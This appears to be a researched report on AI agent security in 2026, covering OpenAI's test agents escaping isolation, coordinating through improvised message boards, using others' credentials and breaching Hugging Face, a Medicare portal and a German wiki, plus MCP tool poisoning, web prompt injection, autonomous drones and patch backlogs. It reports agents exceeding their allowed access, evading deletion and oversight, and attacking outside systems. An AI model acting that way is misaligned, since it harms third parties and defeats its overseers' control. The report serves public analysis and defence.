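| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to Hugging Face the next day |

The discovery on 20 July came 55 days after the first sighting in May. For most of that time, people inside the company had the information but didn't see it as part of a larger pattern. A researcher might see an agent that leaves notes as a curiosity, while a security engineer might see the notes as a channel for coordinating an attack.

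The repairs in early July addressed the service's vulnerabilities but could not remove what the research model had learned, because OpenAI had trained it while the message board and the internet were accessible. On 8 July, one day after testing resumed, agents built a new message board by another method and reached the internet again.

The alert of 19 July came from different test runs, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Responders investigating it found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it didn't yet know whose, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server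 in its own investigation, so it might have identified the source without being contacted.

#### California's lawsuit

OpenAI says the breach resulted from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". California sued the company on 16 November 2026, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape, failed to follow its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards. No court has tested these allegations.

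OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI lab has found. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* also quotes him as saying OpenAI has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened. The company had earlier called the breach a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

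OpenAI's own chronology makes it hard to accept that this general kind of failure was "unexpected". By early July its agents had communicated without permission, reached the internet, used other people's Hugging Face tokens and taken over a shared service. The flaws they exploited later that month were new, and the important alerts are easy to pick out in hindsight. But the 5 July alert showed a complete takeover of the service, and OpenAI restarted the tests two days later.

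### Misbehaviour, misconfiguration and ordinary flaws

The breach required several failures, with different owners and different repairs.

| Cause | Part in the breach | Possible repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaviour | Agents knew the attack was outside their task and went ahead | Retrain the model, give it stricter instructions, or have another model review risky actions |
| Misconfiguration | OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents one shared service and a shared credential | Separate the agents and give each only the access it needs |
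| Ordinary software flaws | The shared service and Hugging Face's systems had vulnerabilities | Their makers patch them |

One way to separate the first two is to ask whether a perfectly obedient agent would have done the same harm. If an engineer tells an agent to attack a practice server but enters a real company's address by mistake, the agent may obey every instruction and still break into that company. The fault is then in the configuration. At Hugging Face, an obedient agent with an impossible task would have reported failure or run out of time.

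Anthropic, Meta and Google have each attributed incidents involving their own models to misconfigured tests. This is plausible, because the people running these tests tell a capable model to attack something and can connect it to the wrong target by mistake. It is also convenient for the companies, since an engineer can correct a network setting much faster than a model's behaviour. To check the explanation, an outsider would need to know whether the agent saw signs that its target was real and carried on, because that would be misbehaviour even if the test was misconfigured.

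CyberScoop reports that OpenAI concluded the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment, meaning the model's behaviour, as of security. But the company argues that its products are much safer than the tested agents. In preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when OpenAI gave them the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

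These results suggest that instructions and review matter a great deal, though OpenAI designed and ran the experiments after the event. Even a hundredfold reduction would leave some attackers when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. It would have cut the 700 attackers to seven. Those seven might have achieved little with fewer others to help them, but one agent started the message board.

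#### Misbehaviour in ordinary runs

Incident reports rarely include the number of runs that passed without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. A published UK AISI study that does include this number found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. If the runs were independent, the true rate for the same agents and tasks could be roughly 4 to 15 per cent.

The 10 runs contained 19 unsanctioned actions, so counting actions would make the problem look almost twice as common as counting runs. The number of runs is the better measure of how often an operator will need to investigate a task. Someone estimating the damage would want to know about each action, because deleting a file requires a different remedy from sending it to a stranger.

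Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5 per cent of certain test runs. Mills (2026) notes in Axios that these were adversarial experiments in which escape was the only way to solve the task. The figure can't be compared with UK AISI's, because the tasks differed and the two organisations counted different acts.

### Searching old records

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases. The search covers about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A single machine reading one gigabyte a second would take about 19 months to read it all. OpenAI can divide the work among many machines, but somebody must still decide what counts as misbehaviour. If the search software wrongly flagged one harmless run in 1,000, 10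 million harmless runs would produce 10,000 false reports for people to check.

OpenAI has found that agents bypassed access controls, used credentials that other people had accidentally published, injected commands into outside systems, and posted material on other people's websites, which it calls "agent spam" (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). The company notifies affected organisations as it identifies them, starting with cases in which an agent may have bypassed security or disrupted a service. It had notified more than 100 by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

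In August, OpenAI wrote that the activity described in its report didn't affect customer data. In September, it disclosed that in other cases, agents in its research environment had sent training and test data to outside services. Mills reports that 53 images from ChatGPT users ended up online. The August statement may still be true of the July breach, but a customer could easily have taken it as reassurance about OpenAI's research agents in general.

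#### The wiki and the Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki to store information and coordinate their work. When an administrator began deleting their pages, one agent made a backup that it expected to survive longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. OpenAI acknowledged the episode after a press report exposed it.

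Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", which it reports in publications such as system cards. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because it had harmed the security of both companies. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI saw the wiki activity as another instance of misbehaviour it had already documented.

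The distinction makes sense for planning research but is a poor rule for deciding whom to tell. A volunteer who runs a wiki needs to know which pages to remove, and is unlikely to read an AI model's system card. The same behaviour can also move from one category to the other. OpenAI's agents were using an improvised message board in May, when they had harmed nobody, and again in July.

The delay was longer in the case of a government's Medicare portal. OpenAI's agents gained access in June, the company learned of this in August, and it told the government in September, two to four months after the agents got in. Until August, neither OpenAI nor the government had detected the access. Between then and OpenAI's disclosure, officials still had no reason to examine or preserve their records from June.

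#### What the totals count

Mills, citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes. These include red teaming and failed attempts, and most aren't known to have harmed anyone. Sources told Mills that the companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a low rate of misbehaviour can produce a very large count. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, for example, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 episodes.

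Other totals in circulation are far smaller, mostly because they count something else.

| Total | What it counts | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tens of thousands | Episodes under review, including failed attempts and deliberate provocation | Mills's unnamed sources |
| More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI notified by 26 September | OpenAI |
| More than 80 | Times OpenAI lost control of agents during testing | OpenAI's admission, as California describes it |
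| 59 | Incidents in a ledger kept by Manifold Security | Manifold |

SGGP, citing NBC News, reports that OpenAI had made public only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control. California says the company has refused to give it detailed information about the full set. The difference between the number of losses of control and the number of affected organisations does not show how much a company is hiding, because a single loss of control can affect several organisations and many affect none.

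Manifold, which found the forged click in Claude for Chrome, calculates that the incidents in its ledger took a median of 70 days to be disclosed. It judges that the root cause has been fully disclosed in about 14 of them, or 24 per cent. Manifold sells security products, and it decides which incidents to include and what counts as full disclosure. Its median probably understates the delay because it covers only known cases. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach eight days after the attack ended, but Hugging Face had already told the public that an AI agent was responsible.

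### Investigations by outsiders

Wijk and colleagues needed OpenAI's cooperation to establish what the agents were trying to do. They spent six days at the company and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data after they raised questions about gaps.

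The company also restricted the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. That left out the May warnings, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, how the company had investigated, and its planned repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues say that they stand by their conclusions and that, except where they note otherwise, the company removed nothing important to them. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

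According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a fuller inquiry should determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the causes. METR expects such an inquiry to take weeks or months. A shorter one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR, which will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may see training data, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. This access would let METR examine training, which the July inquiry did not cover, but OpenAI is again granting it voluntarily.

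Public authorities can demand evidence. State attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August asking it to preserve everything related to the breach, and California later served a subpoena. According to California's complaint, the company responded with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

Outsiders investigating a wartime drone strike are unlikely to get even a redacted log. The drone may destroy its own records on impact, and the military that launched it has good reason to keep any others secret. Investigators reconstructed the drone strike of 6 July 2026 in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, partly from wreckage, and there is still dispute over how much of the attack the drone's software decided.

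A drone's wreckage is better evidence of what the drone was able to do than of what it did on a particular flight. A camera and a processor fast enough to recognise objects would show that it could have guided itself towards a target. But it could also have flown to coordinates that a person entered before launch, or a pilot could have steered it until the last few seconds.

Drones described as "autonomous" differ in how much the software decides. With some, a person selects a vehicle on a screen and the software follows it after the radio link fails. With others, the software searches an area and chooses whom or what to attack. Both kinds could use the same camera and processor.

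Even if investigators knew which of these systems a drone used, they might not be able to tell intended use from malfunction. Damage to a house, for example, could look the same whether the operator aimed at the house, the software mistook it for something else, or a false satellite signal led the drone off course.

Investigators can weigh such evidence by comparing how likely it would be under each explanation:

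odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if intended ÷ chance of the evidence if a malfunction)

Suppose intended use and malfunction seem equally likely at first, and the pattern of damage would occur in 80 per cent of intended strikes and 60 per cent of malfunctions. Seeing that pattern raises the probability of intended use only from 50 to 57 per cent. A recovered memory chip with the house's coordinates in its mission file would change the estimate far more, because a drone that hit the house through a malfunction would rarely have those coordinates in its file by chance.

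Repeated strikes on similar buildings would make a random fault less likely, but every drone with the same software can have the same defect. If the recognition software confuses a type of civilian van with a military vehicle, a series of strikes may look deliberate. To rule out such a defect, investigators would need the software version and the images the drone acted on, or an intact drone of the same type to test.

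## Surveys and scans: how far deployment has outrun testing

On 28 July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that connects agents to tools, published its largest revision so far. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, reports that the four main software kits for the protocol supported the new version by the end of that day. Customers of the internet company Cloudflare began using it right away. Kale, who builds agent systems, argues that the revision moves much of the work of enforcing security from the protocol to the developers who use it. Some of these developers may have tested drafts, but outsiders had no time to examine the finished products before customers began using them.

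Individual cases suggest how long flaws can go undiscovered after deployment. Microsoft's Copilot was in wide use by mid-2024, and Aim Labs found EchoLeak in January 2025, so the flaw may have existed for six months or more. People had been flying DJI's Mini 2 for at least two and a half years when its Bluetooth flaw became public. Both figures are uncertain because a later update may have introduced either flaw. Surveys and scans can add to these cases by showing how widely people use agents and how much testing developers have made public.

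### Adoption and access

The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026. McKinsey's report, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22 per cent. The survey defined agents as systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots.

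The 40 per cent figure comes from 595 respondents. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 13 points. But people chose whether to answer this survey, and 44 per cent of those who use AI in their own work were C-level executives, who may not know exactly what their staff have connected. "Scaling" in one function is also a modest threshold. No more than about 12 per cent of all respondents reported agents at that stage in any single function.

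The share of large organisations with no agents fell only slightly, from 30 to 27 per cent, so most of the growth seems to have come from organisations that were already experimenting or running pilots.

McKinsey's adoption figures don't show what these agents can access. Practitioners quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* give examples, but no measurements, of this access: coding assistants that can write to a company's repositories, automation that can change user accounts, and agents connected to email or finance systems.

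Some better evidence comes from an analysis of the tools themselves. Noma Security, a vendor, examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills (written instructions that an agent loads into its context). According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), half of the servers that could communicate externally also took in untrusted input and had access to sensitive data. Installing one such server can therefore give an agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

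Permission prompts don't always restrict this access as much as users expect. Ox Security, another vendor, tested Anthropic's Claude Code with Haiku 3.5, an older model. A malicious server requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a sensitive file and received it without another prompt. Infosecurity Magazine's *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* summarises Anthropic's reply that this is the documented behaviour of "always allow" and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. Anthropic is right that the software followed the user's setting, but someone who has just approved a request for one harmless file could easily misjudge how much the setting covers.

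### The AI Agent Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had published about 30 agents. They used language models to find 95 candidates. To be included, an agent had to be publicly available by the end of 2025, handle general tasks without programming by the user, and act with limited supervision. It also had to attract a lot of public interest or come from a large or prominent developer. These criteria excluded specialised products, such as agents that only write code.

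Seven researchers used public documents to fill in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, but didn't test the agents themselves. The table shows how many agents had each kind of public evidence.

| Public evidence | Agents |
| --- | --- |
| A bug bounty or disclosure programme | 18 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
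| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

The three agents with documented outside testing were Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 others. Some disclosures also give too little detail to be of much use. For example, HubSpot reports that an outside company, PacketLabs, did a penetration test of its agent builder, but does not publish the method or results.

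Disclosure is not much better for the agents that need the least supervision. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than its underlying model, for only four.

A developer that hasn't published a test may still have run one. The Index marks a field "None found" when it finds no public information, and "None" only when the absence is confirmed. Manus had public information in only one of eight safety fields, but Salt Labs later found that it had a mechanism that recognised a plainly malicious email. The Index therefore shows only that somewhere between five and all 30 of the agents have had internal safety tests.

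The University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes developers as withholding evidence of their safety practices. The Index can't show that, because a developer that disclosed no test results may never have run the tests. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

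*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), an earlier edition published in February 2025, found the same imbalance between information about capabilities and safety. The earlier edition used broader criteria, so comparing the two won't show whether disclosure has improved. The website still carried the 2025 edition in June 2026, so a count of current products might differ.

### Scans of tool marketplaces

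Many agents get their tools from public marketplaces, where almost anyone can offer an MCP server. In October 2025, Li and Gao's *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* reported that there had been little systematic study of this ecosystem's security, although it already contained thousands of community-made servers. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk Insights for Security Leaders* reports that nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a malicious server without any review.

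*A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) describes how Workloft, a small firm, checks the tools its own agents use. Every server supplies a name, a description and an input format for each tool, and an agent reads all of this before it does anything. The scanner requests the same list and searches it for characters invisible to human readers and for attempts to override the agent's instructions, hide something from the user or obtain secrets. It also stores a fingerprint of every approved tool, a short code that changes if the tool's text changes, and alerts someone if the fingerprint is different the next day.

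The scanner caught all 20 poisoned tools that Workloft had planted and raised no false alarms on 42 real ones. By the 3/n rule, however, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent, which would mean about 7,000 false alarms in a marketplace with 100,000 harmless tools. A malicious instruction written in ordinary language could get past the scanner. If a server was malicious from the start, the scanner would store the malicious version's fingerprint as the approved one.

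#### Ox Security's study of 542,207 components

Ox carried out a far larger scan between July and October 2026, covering MCP servers, skills and conventional software packages from the large npm and PyPI collections. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22 per cent of the flagged MCP servers and 26 per cent of the flagged skills contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (instructions planted in a tool's own description).

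The 22 per cent figure covers only servers that Ox had already found suspicious, not all MCP servers. In a marketplace of 20,000 servers, if Ox flagged 1,000, 22 per cent would be 220 servers, or 1.1 per cent of the marketplace. If it flagged 5,000, 22 per cent would be 1,100 servers, or 5.5 per cent. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged, so readers can't work out how common the problem is. The percentage also depends on Ox's rules for flagging, and Ox is a vendor with an interest in the result. munio, which makes another scanner, calls prompt injection rare in its own findings, though both accounts may be correct.

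Of the servers that Ox flagged, 16 per cent contained code that ran as soon as somebody installed or loaded them, but none of the flagged skills did. A conventional scanner that searches only for malicious code would therefore miss many of the components that Ox considers dangerous.

Ox also reports that 82 per cent were malicious in the first version it saw. The magazine doesn't specify, but this is presumably 82 per cent of the components Ox judged malicious. If so, a scanner that only looked for changes would have missed most of them.

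A separate Ox scan of three registries, published in September, found that more than 2 per cent of 5,095 internet addresses belonging to MCP servers no longer led anywhere, and that some of these were for sale. A buyer could put a malicious server at one of these addresses, and agents that still had the address might connect to it.

### Injection attempts on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages. Google first searched for well-known phrases, such as commands for an AI to ignore its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and people checked the results. Searching for phrases alone would have been misleading because most matches came from harmless material, such as articles about prompt injection.

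Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to make AI systems recommend a business. Others were meant to keep AI systems away from a site or to add context to a summary. A small number were meant to steal data, and some to delete files, but Google considered these attempts crude. It didn't see significant use of the advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious group grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the size of the snapshots, which can differ by up to a billion pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers these findings together with similar work by the security company Forcepoint. Its headline is stronger than Google's evidence, which points mostly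 to people experimenting.

Google's method is also much better at finding careless attackers than careful ones. Aim Labs wrote the EchoLeak email as if to a human, so a search for phrases addressed to an AI would probably have missed it. The email also wouldn't have been in the archive, which contains only public web pages and leaves out most social media. Google counted attempts whether or not any agent had followed the instructions.

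### A drone that chose its own target

In January 2026, a BAE Systems drone running software from Scaleout chose a target and struck it in a test. Amir (2026) notes in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone's choice still depended partly on a map drawn by a person.

By the same 95 per cent standard as the 3/n rule, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5 per cent. How often the software would choose the wrong object matters more for safety. To show that this happens in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, testers would need about 300 trials without a mistake. If the error rate might differ between forest and town, or between summer and snow, they would need about 300 for each combination.

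Armed forces can run many of these trials in simulation, but they have good reason to keep the results secret, because a list of the software's mistakes would help an enemy design decoys. The public record therefore reveals even less about how much testing has taken place than it does for commercial agents.

### Why products reach users early

A vendor that releases an agent two months early gets two months of extra revenue. Any harm from a flaw comes later, if at all, and much of it may fall on customers or strangers. Customers could reward more careful vendors only if they could identify them, and a vendor that spends the two months on testing may have little evidence of that work to show them. In the Index, 66 per cent of the safety fields for enterprise agents are empty, compared with 44 per cent for chat agents.

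Buyers also seem to be in a hurry. Only 37 per cent of McKinsey's respondents attribute any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before, yet 60 per cent expect their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year. Fear of falling behind competitors may be part of the reason, but 80 per cent also report that AI has made them more productive, which is a reason to use it regardless of competition.

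Even a buyer who insists on tests can't rely on them for long. PromptArmor found that 37 per cent of the connectors it tracked changed within six weeks. If connectors change independently, a company that tests an agent with three of them has about a 25 per cent chance that all three will be unchanged six weeks later (0.63³). With ten connectors, the chance is about 1 per cent. Help Net Security points out that some MCP servers fetch the newest version of their software every time an agent loads them, so a test result may be out of date by the next session. Skills are usually fixed files that somebody has to update by hand, which makes it easier to keep using the version that passed.

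It may also be unclear who should have tested the complete system. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for an agent's security among the model's developer, the company that deploys the agent, the makers of its tools and harness, the outside services it interacts with, and its users. Almost all the agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so thorough tests of a few models benefit many products. But a model's developer can't test tools that a customer adds later, and the customer has no way to inspect the model.

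A dispute from April 2026 shows how a weakness can be left with no one taking responsibility for fixing it. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports Ox's claim that a flaw in MCP, a protocol Anthropic created, could let attackers run commands on servers. Anthropic called this expected behaviour. Ox says LangChain and FastMCP, which supply software for building on MCP, also replied that it was by design. Each project using MCP therefore had to protect itself, and any project that assumed Anthropic had dealt with the problem would have had no protection.

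### Limited release as a form of testing

Developers can reply that limited deployment itself reveals many flaws. If an agent makes a certain mistake in one task out of 10,000, a developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. A trial with 100,000 real tasks would produce about ten examples. Outside researchers also need the real product, as Aim Labs did to find EchoLeak.

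*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) treats prompt injection as a continuing problem, as OpenAI does. If they are right, another six months of testing would leave fewer undiscovered flaws but would not remove the need to look for them after release.

This is a good argument for a release with few users, narrow permissions and close monitoring, but a weaker one for connecting a new agent to every employee's email. Trials with honest users also reveal malfunctions more readily than vulnerabilities, and a criminal who finds a flaw during the trial may wait until the full release to exploit it. A bug bounty can attract friendly attackers at this stage, but Staufer and colleagues found bounties or disclosure programmes for only 18 of the 30 agents.

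Someone also has to notice the failures. OpenAI's tools raised alerts before the Hugging Face breach, but staff let the tests continue. Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, told ITPro that OpenAI "had all the logs but still didn't catch any of this", which is a little unfair given those alerts.

A drone developer can limit early flights to an empty field, where a failure usually damages only the aircraft. But an empty field has no strangers carrying printed umbrellas and no misleading signs. To see how the drone handles these when it meets them by chance, the developer would have to fly it near people. The developer could instead stage such encounters, but only the ones somebody has thought of.

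## Repair records: how long fixes take and why agent flaws resist them

After someone finds a flaw, users stay exposed until the owner writes a fix and they install it. AI tools now help find flaws in ordinary software faster than many projects can fix them. Public records contain very few flaws in how a model behaves, and such flaws may not have a patch.

### Twice as many records, the same repair time

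Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, compared common expectations about AI and software flaws with ten years of public records. Their preprint, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two universities, has not yet been peer reviewed. They counted 89,749 new CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The share rated high or critical rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent between July and October 2026. Where the age of the code is known, severe bugs at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

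AI tools probably caused much of this increase, but nobody knows how much. Only 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the 2026 records list an AI system as the finder, and most list no tool. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software grew 2.8 times, while those from outside issuers grew 1.6 times, which would make sense if owners were using AI to scan their own code. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the rise, but says there may be other causes. For instance, an organisation that starts to publish records for minor bugs adds to the count even if it finds no more bugs than before.

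Repair times changed little. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, gives each vendor 120 days to release a fix. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the yearly median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Chrome's median time for outside reports fell from 50 days in 2020–2023 to between 36 and 45 days in 2026.

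A steady median fix time is weak evidence that vendors are keeping up, because it covers only the flaws they fixed. If they fix 60 of 100 reported flaws, the median is roughly the time of the 30th fix, but half of the reported flaws aren't fixed until the 50th. A vendor that plans its work around the deadline will also have a steady median until it starts missing that deadline. The latest quarterly median, 148 days, is the highest in the series, but it is based on only 28 cases.

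None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system, so they provide no evidence of how vendors handle flaws that AI tools find. Chrome took 16 to 26 days to fix flaws whose reports name an AI system, less time than it took to fix the others. Those reports may come with better evidence, or the flaws may be easier to fix.

### From a suspected bug to a released fix

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, is one owner that kept up. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, later found 271 bugs for a single Firefox release. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro,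 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026. Mozilla had connected the AI bug search to its existing systems for tracking bugs, checking patches and preparing releases.

Many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers with little time. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws its models have found in such projects. By 2 November 2026 the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, about 3,200 of them without an outside check, and knew of patches for 629. It says human triage and review are the limiting step, and that it hasn't yet been able to report many of the bugs it has confirmed.

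The backlog has grown since the spring. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures from the same page quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Although the patched share doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, the number of unpatched reports tripled from 1,499 to 4,458.

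These rates are approximate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicates from its totals in November. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, also found several patches that seemed to be older than the report of the flaw. Anthropic's definition requires the patch to come after the report, but even then the maintainer may have learned of the flaw from someone else.

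Pesoli and colleagues offer a simple model of why cheaper discovery doesn't make repairs much cheaper:

cost per accepted finding = (generating candidates + validating them + preparing fixes + maintainers' review) ÷ number of real flaws

Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate flaws at $5 each, and half are real. Each candidate takes one hour to validate, and each real flaw takes another four hours to fix and three to review. If labor costs $100 an hour, the total is $455,000, or $910 per real flaw. If the model were free, the cost per real flaw would fall only to $900. If instead 94 per cent of the candidates were real, it would fall to about $812, because fixing and reviewing each flaw would still cost $700.

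In Patch the Planet, a programme run with OpenAI, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits help to find flaws and write the fixes. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) explains that they help with fixes because maintainers have to sort through more reports in the same limited time. In one undated count, the engineers had reported 2,055 issues and written 679 patches, of which maintainers had merged 472, or about 70 per cent. Two thirds of the issues still had no patch. The engineers may have written the easier patches first, so the share merged could fall as they work through the rest.

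### Bulk and curated reports

The share of reported flaws that owners fix varies widely between programmes. Lbath and colleagues call a programme "curated" if it sends outside maintainers a few selected reports, and "bulk" if it sends them many.

| Programme | Type | Reports | Share fixed | When counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 71% | Within 90 days of the report |
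| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | 87 | 94% | October 2026 |
| Project Zero, a Google research team | Curated | 376 | 93% | February 2022, for reports from 2019 to 2021 |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% | February 2026 |
| syzbot, an automatic fuzzer (Linux kernel reports only) | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% | Within 90 days of the report |
| Anthropic, after a firm's review | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% | November 2026 |
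| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% | November 2026 |
| XBOW, an AI agent on HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% | June 2025 |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% | November 2026 |

Maintainers have fixed 5 to 26 per cent of bulk reports and 58 to 94 per cent of curated ones, partly because the bulk reports are newer. Some of Project Zero's reports were three years old, whereas OpenAI announced Patch the Planet on 22 June, about 140 days before the count. If Patch the Planet's reports had arrived evenly and maintainers had fixed every one after exactly 100 days, they would have fixed only 29 per cent by then. A share of 24 per cent therefore does not prove that most of these flaws will stay unfixed.

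The reports also differ in quality and severity. A team that sends 87 reports can pick the flaws most worth fixing. The reports that Anthropic sent directly may include false alarms, which leave maintainers nothing to fix. Lbath and colleagues accept that how a report is sent can't explain the whole difference.

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot are easier to compare, because both are automatic fuzzers and both figures cover 90 days. The gap between 71 per cent for OSS-Fuzz and 26 per cent for syzbot suggests that building discovery into the owner's own work helps, although the syzbot figure covers only the Linux kernel, where repairs may be harder. Both figures predate AI-based discovery, so maintainers were already leaving most bulk reports unfixed.

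### Two forecasts for ordinary code

Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. An owner can scan code before releasing it, whereas an attacker usually has to wait for the release. AI tools can also write fixes, and by October 2025 agents had patched real software without human help. OpenAI reports that 0.53 per cent of fixes from Defense Factory, its repair service for selected partners, were later rolled back, but a fix that stays in place can still leave part of a hole open. Some practitioners expect the surge of reports to end once AI tools have gone through the existing code.

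Others, including Pesoli and colleagues, expect more flaws to be found than can be fixed. An earlier study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw. The old, severe bugs that Lbath and colleagues could date also show no sign of running out.

Small changes in the rate of repair could determine which of these forecasts is right. Suppose a project has 1,000 flaws. If it fixes 200 a year and adds 150 in new code, it will take 20 years to remove them all. If it fixes 400 a year, it will take four years, but if it also adds 400 a year, it will never finish. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in most projects. For now, the hopeful forecast fits owners such as Mozilla that scan and repair their own code, and the gloomier one fits maintainers who receive bulk reports from outside.

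Faster discovery also makes coordinated disclosure less reliable, because keeping a flaw secret for 90 days protects users only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. A 2017 estimate put the chance of someone else finding a given flaw at about 5.7 per cent a year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

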